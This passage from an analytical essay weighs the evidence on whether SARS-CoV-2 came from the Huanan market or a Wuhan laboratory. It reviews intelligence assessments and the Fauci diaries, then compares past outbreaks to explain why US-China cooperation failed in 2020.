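But the modelling is fragile. Outside readers found errors in the code, and correcting them cut the support for two jumps over one from a factor of about 60 to about 4. Pekar's team had also excluded some apparently intermediate genomes as sequencing errors. Other scientists think some may be real, in which case one lineage could have evolved into the other inside people. Bloom's 2025 paper on the virus's family tree argues that the surviving data cannot show where the tree begins.

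The evidence that both lineages were at the market is stronger than the evidence that they arrived separately. At first, scientists had found only lineage B there, which suggested that lineage A had been spreading elsewhere beforehand. Chinese researchers then reported lineage A in a swab taken at the market on 1 January 2020. Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues confirmed the result in *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter*, the preprint of a paper published in 2024. They also note that a map shared during the WHO visit showed a patient at the same stall who had fallen ill by 15 December. The map in the final report does not show that patient. It can no longer be assumed that only lineage B was at the market, though one swab is limited evidence and a customer could have brought lineage A in by January.

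### Raccoon dogs and virus in the same stall

Raccoon dogs are fox-like animals that people in China farm for fur and meat. In experiments they catch SARS-CoV-2 and pass it on. Worobey and colleagues found that traders were selling live raccoon dogs and other susceptible mammals at the Huanan market in November 2019. *What we can and cannot learn from SARS-CoV-2 and animals* reports that by late January 2020 China CDC had found the virus in 33 of 585 market samples, and that 31 of the 33 came from the western side, where the wildlife stalls were.

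Crits-Christoph and colleagues examined one of these stalls more closely, using the sequence data that China CDC made public in 2023. Chinese investigators had taken ten swabs there on 12 January 2020. Standard tests found the virus on a cart, on the floor and on a machine for removing hair and feathers, and sequencing found traces in two more swabs. All five swabs contained raccoon dog DNA, together with DNA from bamboo rats and rabbits. They also contained human DNA, but each had more DNA from some other mammal. The drain in front of the stall also tested positive later that month and again in February. Edward Holmes, the virologist who posted Zhang's genome, had seen caged raccoon dogs at what appears to be the same stall in 2014.

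The animals had already gone. Disinfection of the market began on 30 December, according to *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*, and the market closed on 1 January. A swab taken after that can show that a raccoon dog and the virus were both at the stall, but possibly weeks apart. An infected stallholder who coughed over an emptied cart could have left the same traces, although nobody reported a human case at that stall.

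Bloom raised a second problem in 2023. Across the whole market, the swabs with the most virus tended to contain DNA from fish, which cannot catch it. Crits-Christoph's team replies that infected people had spread the virus around the fish stalls by then, and that China CDC's choice of which swabs to sequence made wildlife look less associated with the virus than it was. Both points are fair, but they weaken any attempt to identify the source from these samples. When the team compared only the wildlife stalls, porcupine and marmot DNA correlated with the virus more strongly than raccoon dog DNA did, and the team does not take that as evidence that porcupines were the source.

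The swabs therefore show that animals that could have carried the virus were at the market around the time the outbreak began, but not that any of them was infected. China CDC tested some mammals at the market, including 52 rabbits, 16 hedgehogs and six badgers, but no raccoon dogs, civets or porcupines from the stalls.

### A coronavirus laboratory in the same city

Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from the caves where horseshoe bats carry the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2. Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had spent years collecting viruses from such caves. They also built chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different natural ones, to see which could infect human cells. The US National Institutes of Health paid for some of this work. Many people find it hard to believe that a new bat coronavirus appeared by chance in one of the few cities with a laboratory of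 this kind.

The distance has a precedent, however, because the first SARS virus also came from bats in the far southwest, and traders' animals carried it to Guangdong and Hubei. Crits-Christoph and colleagues found a bamboo rat coronavirus at the Huanan market that closely matched one from a farm in Guangxi, in southern China, so infected animals, or at least their viruses, were travelling to Wuhan in 2019. Either theory involves a coincidence: a virus from animals emerging near a leading coronavirus laboratory, or a virus from that laboratory causing its first known cluster at a wildlife market across the city. The laboratory's proximity is a real reason for suspicion, but it cannot settle the origin without evidence that the laboratory had the virus.

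The safety record adds to the suspicion. The Wuhan institute had a laboratory at the highest of the four biosafety levels, but did some of its coronavirus work at the second, BSL-2. At that level, staff typically wear gloves and laboratory coats and do risky work in ventilated cabinets. At the third, they also wear respiratory protection and work in a room with controlled airflow. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who chaired the *Lancet* medical journal's COVID-19 commission, wrote in *The Origins of COVID-19 and the Urgent Case for U.S.-Sino Cooperation* (2021) that many scientists thought BSL-2 inadequate for this work.

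The standard reply is that even a careless laboratory cannot leak a virus it does not have. The closest relative the institute had reported, RaTG13, shares about 96 percent of its genome with SARS-CoV-2. That leaves more than 1,100 differences, far too many for scientists to have turned one into the other by any ordinary experiment. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, told NPR that no one had a precursor similar enough. A safer claim is that no one is known to have had one, because the institute took its main virus database offline in September 2019 and outsiders have never been able to check the full collection.

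### The grant proposal and the furin site

The lab-leak case became much more specific in September 2021, when an online group published a grant application called DEFUSE. EcoHealth Alliance, Peter Daszak's New York non-profit, had submitted it in 2018 to DARPA, the US military's research agency, requesting about $14 million. The Wuhan institute and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, were partners. DEFUSE proposed collecting SARS-like viruses from bats, looking for sites where human enzymes could cut their spike proteins, and inserting such sites into viruses that lacked them.

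SARS-CoV-2 has such a feature, the *furin cleavage site*. The spike, a protein on the outside of the virus, attaches to a cell, and an enzyme has to cut it before the virus can enter. Furin, an enzyme found throughout the human body, cuts proteins at a particular short run of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. SARS-CoV-2 has four extra amino acids at the junction between the spike's two halves, which create such a run. New virus particles therefore leave an infected cell with many of their spikes already cut, which helps them infect cells in the airways. No other known SARS-like virus has a furin site at that position.

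People were understandably alarmed that scientists had proposed inserting this type of site into this type of virus, with a partner in Wuhan, less than two years before a virus with such a site appeared there. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, called the site's genetic sequence a "smoking gun" in 2021, but soon said he had gone too far.

The counterarguments are also good. DARPA turned the proposal down, and nobody has shown that the partners did the work anyway. The plan assigned most of the engineering to North Carolina. Furin sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS and two that cause colds. The site in SARS-CoV-2 is also an imperfect target for furin, and an engineer might have been expected to use a better one.

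None of these points is conclusive. Scientists often begin a project before they have a grant for it, and the Wuhan institute had Chinese funding. In a draft of the application, Baric wrote that American researchers would "likely freak out" if the Chinese partners grew the viruses at BSL-2, so at least some of the applicants expected that the work could be done in Wuhan. Because the plan was to look for sites that occur in nature, the imperfect target is weaker evidence than it first seems. DEFUSE shows that the scientists had the idea and much of the technique, but it does not show that they had the missing virus.

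The furin site and DEFUSE would be irrelevant if a researcher had caught a natural virus in a cave. Sachs notes that the genome has no conclusive "fingerprint" of manipulation.

### Sick researchers and missing animals

In January 2021, days before Trump left office, the State Department said that several researchers at the Wuhan institute had fallen ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms consistent with COVID-19 or common seasonal illnesses. Later press reports put the number at three and mentioned hospital visits. If one of them did have COVID-19 in November, a lab leak would be by far the best explanation for the pandemic.

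The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reviewed the reports in June 2023 and concluded that they supported neither theory. It agreed that several workers had been ill, but said that some of their symptoms did not suggest COVID-19 and that it had no sign that any had been hospitalized with a COVID-like illness. Coughs are common in any large workplace in November. The institute says its staff tested negative for antibodies, but nobody outside China has been able to check the tests. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* adds that none of the 174 known December patients was a scientist working on bat coronaviruses, but that list almost certainly omits many mild cases.

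The lab-leak side's best general argument is that no one has found an infected animal. Within months of recognising SARS in 2003, scientists had found nearly identical viruses in market civets. Almost seven years after the Wuhan outbreak, they have found nothing similar for SARS-CoV-2.

The two searches were very different, though. During the SARS outbreak, markets and farms stayed open for more than a year after the first human cases, so investigators could test the animals. In early 2020, according to Worobey and colleagues, farmers in western Hubei, who had supplied the Huanan market, released, sold or killed nearly a million animals, apparently without anyone testing them for the new virus. The many negative tests from elsewhere in China therefore count against spillover only to the extent that someone also looked in the right places, and nobody outside China can show that anyone did.

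### What the intelligence agencies concluded

Intelligence agencies had some secret information, but as far as anyone has disclosed, it included no infected animal or virus sample. They too have mostly been weighing circumstantial evidence, and they disagree about the origin.

| Date of judgement | Who made it | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, reported March 2025 | BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | Laboratory accident, 80–95 percent likely | No level reported |
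| May 2020, released June 2026 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (US) | Equal weight to natural emergence, a leak of a natural virus and a leak of an altered one | No level reported |
| August 2021 | Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural exposure | Low |
| August 2021, confirmed in public February 2023 | FBI | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| August 2021 | Three other US agencies, including the CIA | Undecided | None |
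| Reported February 2023 | US Department of Energy, previously undecided | Laboratory accident | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related | Low |

The confidence levels in the last column describe how good the evidence is, though people often misread them as probabilities. An agency can think something likely while having little evidence for it. Suppose a mechanic hears by phone that a car won't start on a freezing morning. The mechanic may well think there is an 80 percent chance that the battery is flat, because it usually is, but would have low confidence in that estimate, because one look under the bonnet could change it to 5 or 99 percent.

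In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It thought its evidence was thin enough that new information could reverse the judgement. Low confidence is a reason not to rely heavily on the CIA's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false. The agencies that favoured a natural origin also had low confidence, so dismissing the CIA's view on this ground would mean dismissing theirs too.

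The German figure, by contrast, gives a probability without a confidence level, so it sounds firmer than the American judgements even if the evidence behind it was no better. The BND drew partly on public material. The German government kept the estimate secret for years and did not ask outside scientists to examine it until late 2024.

Counting agencies isn't much help either, since they were largely reading the same reports. Going by their published judgements, a majority still favours a natural origin, with the National Intelligence Council and four agencies on that side and the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA favouring a laboratory origin. In June 2026 the Indian news agency IANS (2026) still described the American agencies as long divided. But both agencies that changed their position moved from undecided to a laboratory origin. The CIA did not suggest it had found decisive new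 evidence. It announced its view two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured the lab-leak explanation, became its director, though the review had begun under his predecessor.

In 2021 most US intelligence agencies thought, with low confidence, that SARS-CoV-2 had not been genetically engineered, and all agreed that it was not a biological weapon.

### Washington's position since 2025

The White House has dropped these qualifications. On its *Lab Leak* page, published in April 2025, it says the most likely origin is an accident involving gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, such as infecting human cells. Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026) sets out the page's arguments but wrongly presents it as new.

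Two of the White House's arguments, the presence of the laboratory and its inadequate safety, are reasonable grounds for suspicion. The White House also says that researchers fell ill with COVID-like symptoms, but little is known about those illnesses. It says the virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature". If this means the furin site, it is wrong, because other coronaviruses have one naturally. It also says that all cases came from a single introduction into humans. That is possible, but one infected raccoon dog could explain it just as well as one infected technician. Finally, it argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now, which assumes that someone in China looked for it properly and would have published it.

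The newest official material came out on 18 June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard's last day as Director of National Intelligence (The Washington Times, 2026). In the ODNI press statement *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, Gabbard treats the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact. The statement accuses Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious disease institute until 2022, of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. It gives no confidence level and reports no new joint judgement by the intelligence agencies.

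The documents released with the statement are more cautious. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes the most interesting of them, the Livermore report of 27 May 2020. Its analysts listed four requirements for a leak of an altered virus: a closely related virus, a method of modifying it, experiments with the human receptor the virus uses, and a safety failure. They judged that all the necessary conditions were present at the Wuhan institute in mid-to-late 2019. But they gave natural emergence the same weight as each of the two kinds of leak. Taken literally, "equal weight" implies a two-thirds chance of a laboratory accident, though the analysts do not appear to have put it that way.

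Large parts of the report are still blacked out, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning. The first condition is the most disputed, because virologists such as Garry say nobody had a virus that close. In a March 2020 email, another intelligence analyst wanted "a very high threshold" before anyone concluded that the virus was a product of gain-of-function work.

James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an ODNI inquiry into the origin, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that CIA analysts had repeatedly favoured a lab leak between 2021 and 2023 and that managers had altered or buried their findings. The CIA called this "dishonest political theater". Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. If the rest of his testimony is right, the CIA was officially undecided before 2025 while its specialists held a more definite view. Concealing that view would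 be a serious failure, but the analysts could still have been mistaken about the origin.

The argument about disclosure continued in late November. Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more records. The officer said the reports remained readable after redaction.

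### The Fauci diaries

In late July 2026, Rand Paul, the Republican senator who chairs the committee investigating the origin, published 1,141 pages of what he called Fauci's diary entries, covering December 2019 to December 2022. Paul wrote that what Fauci recorded privately and what he told the country were "two different stories".

On 26 January 2020 Fauci wrote that "the market was not the source, it was the amplifier". Paul took this to mean that Fauci had privately ruled the market out. But NPR points out that Fauci added in the same entry that "somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans". He doubted only that the spillover happened at the market. He was also relying on the information available that week, when the earliest known patient seemed to have no connection to the market. The earliest known patient is now a seller who worked there.

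The entry for 1 February supports Paul's case more strongly. Fauci listed a dozen scientists who had discussed by telephone whether a key part of the genome could have evolved naturally, and noted that only two spoke in favour of a natural origin. Some of the participants later wrote *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a March 2020 paper that called every laboratory scenario implausible. Officials used it for years to dismiss the idea of a lab leak. The White House says Fauci prompted the paper to promote the natural explanation.

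These scientists were entitled to change their minds, and they had new data to consider, including related viruses from pangolins. Goodrum suggested to NPR that Fauci may have been less certain among colleagues than in front of a frightened public. That is understandable, but it doesn't excuse telling the public that a question was closed when the experts had just been arguing about it. Fauci's institute had also helped pay for the research in Wuhan, so he was a poor choice to judge the question. In July 2021, intelligence officials considered asking him to review an assessment but decided against it because of this conflict of interest.

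*Proximal Origin* shares four of its five authors (Andersen, Garry, Holmes and Andrew Rambaut) with both of the market papers described above. Those papers are less independent of the early consensus than they appear, and Paul's supporters are entitled to distrust that consensus. But anyone can reanalyse the maps and sequences, and critics who did so found the errors in Pekar's model. The diaries show that experts were less sure in early 2020 than they later sounded, but the diaries contain no known evidence about what happened in Wuhan.

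Fauci appeared before Paul's committee on 29 July and declined to answer questions, invoking the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. He said he was following legal advice and accused Paul of trying to get him indicted.

### What experts think

In February 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published the best survey of scientists on the origin. It asked 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from 47 countries how likely they thought each explanation was. On average they put a natural origin at 77 percent and a research accident at 21 percent. About one in five thought a natural origin was no more likely than the alternatives. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the DEFUSE proposal, which suggests that many had not studied the dispute closely.

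Good Judgment, a company that employs forecasters with strong track records, got nearly the same answer in 2024 from people outside the field: 74 percent for a natural origin and 25 percent for an accident. But in April 2025 France's National Academy of Medicine adopted, by a very large majority, a report that leaned towards a laboratory error.

These figures predate the documents of 2026, which should not change them much. A probability of about three in four for spillover seems reasonable. At those odds, the White House is wrong to present the lab leak as established, and *Proximal Origin* was wrong to call a laboratory accident implausible. The American public, most of whom believe in a lab leak, and the virologists who treat the question as settled are both more certain than the evidence justifies.

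### The records that could settle it

China holds most of the missing evidence, though some of it may no longer exist.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Samples and sales records from the farms and traders that supplied the market | An animal infected before the outbreak, which would nearly prove spillover |
| The Wuhan institute's virus database, freezer inventory, notebooks and unpublished sequences | A virus close enough to be the parent of SARS-CoV-2, which would nearly prove a research accident |
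| Medical files and stored blood from the institute's staff in late 2019 | Whether the sick researchers had COVID-19 |
| The case records and hospital files of the December patients | Whether doctors found patients near the market because they looked there |
| The unreleased early genomes | Whether lineages A and B came from one jump or two |

The first two rows matter most because only they could identify the source directly. The others would make one theory more or less likely. Some laboratory records are also in the United States. In 2021, Sachs asked for the American partners' notebooks and field records as well as the Chinese ones. The US government could publish the American records without China's permission.

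Positive evidence of the origin would be much more persuasive than a search that found nothing. If Chinese officials opened the institute's notebooks now and they contained nothing suspicious, many Americans would say that someone had removed the incriminating pages during the past seven years, and nobody could prove otherwise. An audit in early 2020 might have cleared the laboratory, if it was innocent. Beijing probably can no longer prove the laboratory's innocence with its own files, and an old farm sample from an infected animal may be the only evidence that could.

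## Why cooperation failed

Both governments wanted the virus gone, and they had worked together against disease before. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank, lists joint efforts against SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014, and calls that work "self-interested, not altruistic". The two governments had at least as much self-interest in cooperating in 2020, when the disease was killing people in both countries, but they mostly fought. Writers have attributed the failure to the rivalry between the two powers, the particular leaders, officials' fear of blame, and uncertainty about where the virus came from. Fear of blame explains more of the failure than the other causes do, but not all of it.

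### Four explanations

Thomas Wright, an American foreign policy analyst who wrote a book about the pandemic with Colin Kahl, sees rivalry as the main reason cooperation failed. In *The Center Cannot Hold*, an essay reprinted in Majalla, he describes two episodes that US embassy officials in Beijing recounted to him and Kahl. In 2018 and 2019, China would not fully share samples of H7N9, a bird flu that experts feared could start the next pandemic. In 2019, the embassy planned an event for the 40th anniversary of diplomatic relations, with health cooperation as the success story. All the Chinese health officials due to speak cancelled the day before, as trade tensions rose.

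If rivalry is the cause, cooperation should rise and fall with the general state of relations, regardless of the disease or who is in office. Wright doubts that the United States could have secured cooperation by easing tensions. European governments were much keener than the Trump administration to work with China, yet Beijing became more confrontational towards them too. This is a good argument against American concessions, but it also weakens the rivalry explanation. China also withheld information from the WHO and from friendly scientists, so competition with the United States can't be the main reason for its secrecy.

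Rivalry helped in one respect. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, had reported on SARS from China as a journalist and distrusted the official news from Wuhan. According to Wright, this suspicion led him and his colleagues to take the virus seriously in early January, sooner than many European officials did. But Pottinger and his colleagues failed to persuade Trump to prepare.

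Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University and a former State Department official, pays more attention to the leaders. In *A Modern Tragedy?* (2020), he compares the crisis to a Greek play, in which the characters' flaws lead them to a disaster none of them wants. China's leaders feared losing their legitimacy at home. Trump distrusted experts, was running for re-election and would not admit mistakes. The Democrats then attacked him for being too soft on China, and one of their campaign groups complained that he had let American masks go there, so any deal with Beijing that year could have lost him votes.

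On this view, different leaders or a different year might have produced a better result. The evidence for that is mixed. Trump was at his friendliest toward China in January 2020, when it was withholding the genome, and China rejected the second phase of the WHO study six months after he left office. But Xi was in power throughout, so these facts bear only on the American leadership. According to Wright, WHO officials thought Xi was less open to outside pressure than earlier Chinese leaders, which is one reason they flattered Beijing instead of criticising it.

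Trump did affect when American policy changed. Two officials who favoured engagement told Wright that Trump had restrained the advisers who wanted to contain China, until he decided in March that the virus threatened his re-election. Their account fits the change in his public statements.

Christensen proposed a ceasefire, in which both governments would stop criticising each other's early response and promise to accept an international investigation of every country's mistakes later. China partly did this on 18 May 2020, when Xi told the WHO's member states that it would support a review of the global response once the virus was under control. But the following year China refused to share patient records or allow laboratory audits. Delaying an investigation also loses evidence, because antibodies fade and farmers sell their animals. A ceasefire might have saved lives by making it easier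 to share treatments and supplies, but it would probably have made the origin even harder to find.

A third explanation, which overlaps with Christensen's account, concerns officials' incentives more than their personalities. Chinese officials are often punished for disasters they could not have prevented. Christensen argues that Xi's anti-corruption campaign made this worse, because most officials have something in their files that an investigator could use, so they avoid drawing attention to themselves. In Wuhan, this contributed to the local delays of December and January.

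In an article for East Asia Forum, Suisheng Zhao, a political scientist at the University of Denver, describes similar behaviour by the leaders of both governments. Beijing dismissed Hubei's Communist Party chief and several other officials, and began blaming foreigners after it had contained the virus. Trump gave a false timeline of his own response and blamed China and the WHO.

If fear of blame is why cooperation failed, secrecy should start before any foreigner makes an accusation, whether relations between the countries are good or bad. It should ease when leaders find someone else to blame. Governments should also be willing to cooperate against a disease that began elsewhere.

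Fewer people argue that the unclear origin was itself a separate reason cooperation failed. Wang Jisi of Peking University came close to this view in March 2020. *No choice but to cooperate* (2020), Tsinghua University's record of a webinar, reports his complaint that the "blame game" over the origin had spread from officials to hate speech on social media in both countries. While nobody can prove where a danger came from, neither government has to give up its preferred story, and each can believe the worst of the other. If this ruined cooperation, rivals should cooperate better when they know the source, and a quarrel should fade once the source is proven.

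### The Security Council and the G7

On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that health workers could deal with the virus. The UN Security Council took 100 days to support his call. The delay shows what the US and Chinese governments were unwilling to sign.

On 18 March, before Guterres spoke, Estonia, then an elected member of the Security Council, proposed a short press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether a pandemic was a matter of international peace and security. According to East Asia Forum, China also objected to a call for all countries to show "full transparency", which it took as a veiled attack.

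France tried to get the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree on a resolution, but the talks stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China, according to *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) by Security Council Report, an independent group that monitors the Council. By about mid-April, France had persuaded the United States and China to call the virus COVID-19.

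On 14 April, Trump suspended funding for the WHO. China insisted that the resolution mention the WHO, and the United States refused. American diplomats offered to drop all their other demands, including wording on "transparency", if the text left the WHO out. In early May France and Tunisia, which were drafting the resolution, tried the phrase "specialized health agencies". They thought the United States had agreed, but it objected at the last moment.

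The Council eventually settled on a very indirect reference to the WHO. It noted that it had "considered" an earlier UN General Assembly resolution that praised the WHO. The Council adopted the text unanimously on 1 July, and UN News pointed out that it did not mention the WHO by name.

The legal commentary *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* (ESIL Reflections) attributes the delay partly to the dispute over the virus's source and name. That dispute took up roughly the first month, and a dispute over the WHO took up more than two. Both were about blame. Nobody on the Council denied that doctors had first found the virus in Wuhan, but the Americans wanted the Council to link China's name to the pandemic. Later, they wanted it to avoid endorsing the WHO, which Trump was accusing of helping China.

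It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. The Conversation's *Coronavirus* reports that 16 armed groups had paused their fighting by early May, and that fighting had resumed in Yemen and Colombia by the time the Council acted. An earlier resolution would have given the ceasefires more political weight, but it might not have saved many of them, because combatants often ignore the Council.

The G7 failed in a similar way without China present. On 25 March its foreign ministers agreed that they should work together against the virus, but Mike Pompeo wanted their statement to call it the "Wuhan virus" and the Europeans refused. The ministers issued no statement. *G-7 foreign ministers spar over coronavirus amid pandemic* (Associated Press, 2020) reports that American officials said they had never planned one, which is hard to believe given what European diplomats told the agency. The G7's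 finance ministers had published a joint statement the day before, using the name COVID-19, so the seven governments could agree when nobody insisted on blaming China.

In September 2014 the Security Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, with strong support from both Washington and Beijing. Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020) notes that the Council's resolutions on HIV and Ebola before 2020 had mentioned the WHO. In 2020 each government objected to something it had accepted when the disease came from elsewhere. China doubted that disease was the Council's business, and the United States would not let the Council name the WHO.

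### Earlier outbreaks

SARS is the closest precedent. In the winter of 2002–03, officials in the southern province of Guangdong hid the disease from both Beijing and foreigners. The WHO heard about it from an unofficial source on 10 February 2003, and when it asked, the Chinese government said the outbreak was under control. Seligsohn's *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship* describes how slowly China then yielded. A WHO team arrived on 23 February and waited nine days to visit Guangdong's capital. A second team got permission to go there on 3 April, the day after the WHO issued its toughest travel warning up to that point.

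After a retired military doctor exposed cases in Beijing, the Chinese government admitted on 20 April that it had an epidemic. It dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and began to welcome foreign help. The US CDC lent about 40 staff to the WHO's Beijing office. They entered China on UN documents instead of American official passports, which made it easier for China to accept them. The outbreak was over by July.

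China concealed SARS for longer than it concealed COVID-19, although relations with Washington were much better in 2003. This is strong evidence for the blame explanation. The speed of the change after 20 April 2003 also supports it, because by then the leadership had officials to punish. Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist at Villanova University, adds that the WHO had served as a go-between, and that the United States gave up this advantage in 2020 by attacking the WHO. But a go-between helps only if both governments use what it provides, and Washington seems to have made little use of what an American expert learned on the WHO's mission to China in February 2020.

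In 2009 the United States had to report a new virus. Its laboratories confirmed the first American case of H1N1 swine flu on 15 April, and the CDC published the complete gene sequences nine days later, according to the timeline in Hong and colleagues. American and Chinese health officials then shared information to track the virus and develop a vaccine. The virus's origin was not entirely clear at the time. In May an Australian virologist, Adrian Gibbs, suggested that it might have come from a laboratory error. The WHO examined the idea and rejected it within days, and neither government used it against the other. An unclear origin therefore doesn't start a quarrel unless governments want one.

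The response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic is the best example of cooperation. In *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*, Gayle Smith, who helped run the American response from the White House, recalls showing the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, a graph of how the epidemic would grow and telling him that only their two countries were big enough to bend the curve. That November, Cui brought her a photograph of American soldiers unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese planes. Experts from both countries worked together in laboratories in Sierra Leone. In 2020, Cui publicly rejected the US Army theory.

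Smith had good reason to remember the episode fondly, but she doesn't exaggerate China's part. China gave far less than the United States, and the two armies attended the same meetings but didn't coordinate much on the ground. She also thinks China had selfish reasons to help, since it had investments and thousands of workers in West Africa and a chance to look responsible. The two governments were already arguing about Taiwan, trade and cybersecurity, but neither had to defend itself over the epidemic because it had begun in Guinea.

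The other comparison is the anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a closed Soviet city with a military biology facility. American intelligence agencies came to suspect an accident at the facility, partly because satellite images showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, called the accusation a lie meant to speed up the arms race, and kept investigators out.

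Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a respected Harvard biologist, found the tainted-meat story plausible (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). He had some reason to distrust the American agencies, because another of their charges, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain", had proved unsubstantiated.

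The false account lasted until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, president of Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, admitted the accident. Yeltsin had run the Communist Party in the region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. Meselson's team then visited the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the facility. But in 1998 a Russian general told a newspaper that his own computer analysis gave the highest score to sabotage by someone trying to discredit the laboratory.

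Sverdlovsk fits the idea that an unclear origin prolongs a dispute, since the Soviet story lasted for as long as the Soviet government could keep people out. But the people responsible for the accident always knew its origin, and they created the uncertainty to avoid blame. The case is weaker evidence about cooperation because the leak was not a shared threat. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and Americans were in no danger.

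Smallpox is a better Cold War case for that. From the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the WHO's successful campaign to eradicate the disease, even though they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. An American doctor led the campaign, and the Soviets donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

| Case | Relations | Origin | What the rivals shared |
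|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1967–80 (US and USSR) | Hostile, with periods of détente | Ancient, so nobody to blame | Vaccine, staff and money |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 (US and USSR) | Bad and worsening | Disputed until 1992 | A false account, then access in 1992 |
| SARS, 2003 | Fairly good | Southern China | Little until 20 April, then a great deal |
| H1N1, 2009 | Good | North America, exact source unknown | Genome within nine days, vaccine research |
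| Ebola, 2014 | Competitive but working | West Africa | Laboratories, staff and supplies |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Bad and worsening | Wuhan, but the source disputed | Genome after a delay, few samples or patient records |

Fear of blame is the explanation that best fits these cases. The rivals cooperated most easily on smallpox and Ebola, for which neither was responsible. In Sverdlovsk, Guangdong and Wuhan, the suspected government hid the facts, whether relations between the rivals were good or bad. H1N1 is a partial exception, because American officials published information quickly even though the outbreak was in their own country. But flu pandemics are a familiar natural hazard, and few people would have held the CDC responsible for one.

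The American death toll is one likely reason cooperation failed in 2020 but not in 2003, a difference that fear of blame does not explain. SARS killed nobody in the United States, so Americans had little to be angry about in 2003. By the end of April 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 60,000 Americans, and Trump needed an excuse as badly as Chinese officials did. The rivalry between the two countries made it easy for each government to blame the other.

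There is also one good piece of evidence that rivalry was itself a cause. When H7N9 appeared in 2013, Chinese scientists shared data on it and did joint research with the CDC. Five years later, with the same kind of virus and the same Chinese leader, China withheld samples. Relations had changed by then, but so had China's rules and the American commitment to cooperation. From April 2018, China required researchers to send data through government centres before foreigners could use it, and the US had let agreements lapse and cut staff. But those changes were partly results of the rivalry.

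Six cases are too few to separate four explanations, because the causes tend to occur together. In 2020, relations were bad, both leaders were nationalists, the death toll was enormous and the origin was disputed. Telling the causes apart would require an outbreak of unclear origin that killed hundreds of thousands of people in two countries on good terms, and there has not been one. The choice of cases also affects how important rivalry appears. It would seem to be a complete explanation if the only cases were Sverdlovsk and COVID-19, but would hardly seem to matter if they were smallpox and SARS.

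### What the quarrel did not stop

The two countries' scientists kept working together. *Consolidation in a crisis* (Fry, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared coronavirus papers from 2018 and 2019 with those from January to late April 2020. Papers with authors in both China and the United States rose from 3.6 to 4.9 percent of the world total. The 2020 share works out to a little over 200 joint papers in less than four months, about as many as in the previous two years, though only the later count includes preprints.

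The increase is less impressive than it looks, because Chinese scientists were suddenly writing a much larger share of all the papers. In the same figures, the share of Chinese coronavirus papers with an American co-author fell from about 16 to 13 percent, while the share of American papers with a Chinese co-author rose from about 10 to 18 percent. Americans sought out Chinese partners, who had the first patients, but Chinese scientists mostly published without American co-authors.

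The research partnership survived the worst of the accusations. *Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature* counted 729 joint papers, more than either country wrote with any other. Americans co-authored 13 percent of the Chinese papers dated June 2020 or later, compared with 8 percent of those from before May. Some of that work must have begun months earlier, so the rise may partly reflect publishing delays. *One-year in* (Wagner, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that China's output and its share of international work both fell over the full year, as its outbreak faded and other countries caught up.

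*Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) found that joint Chinese and American papers on all subjects began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic. Neither country's work with Europe showed a similar drop, so lockdowns and closed borders are a poor explanation. Wagner and Cai blame political tension over technology and intellectual property. The pandemic gave scientists an urgent reason to work together on coronavirus research despite the wider decline.

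Publishing the virus's genome did more good than any of these papers. After Zhang Yongzhen's team released it on 11 January 2020, companies around the world could design vaccines without a sample of the virus. Moderna's first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, about nine weeks later. The Chinese government deserves only part of the credit, since Zhang published the genome before the government approved its release. But the government never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine, the type Moderna makes, for general use on the mainland, and it declined American vaccine donations in late 2022, when the virus was killing large numbers of old people in China.

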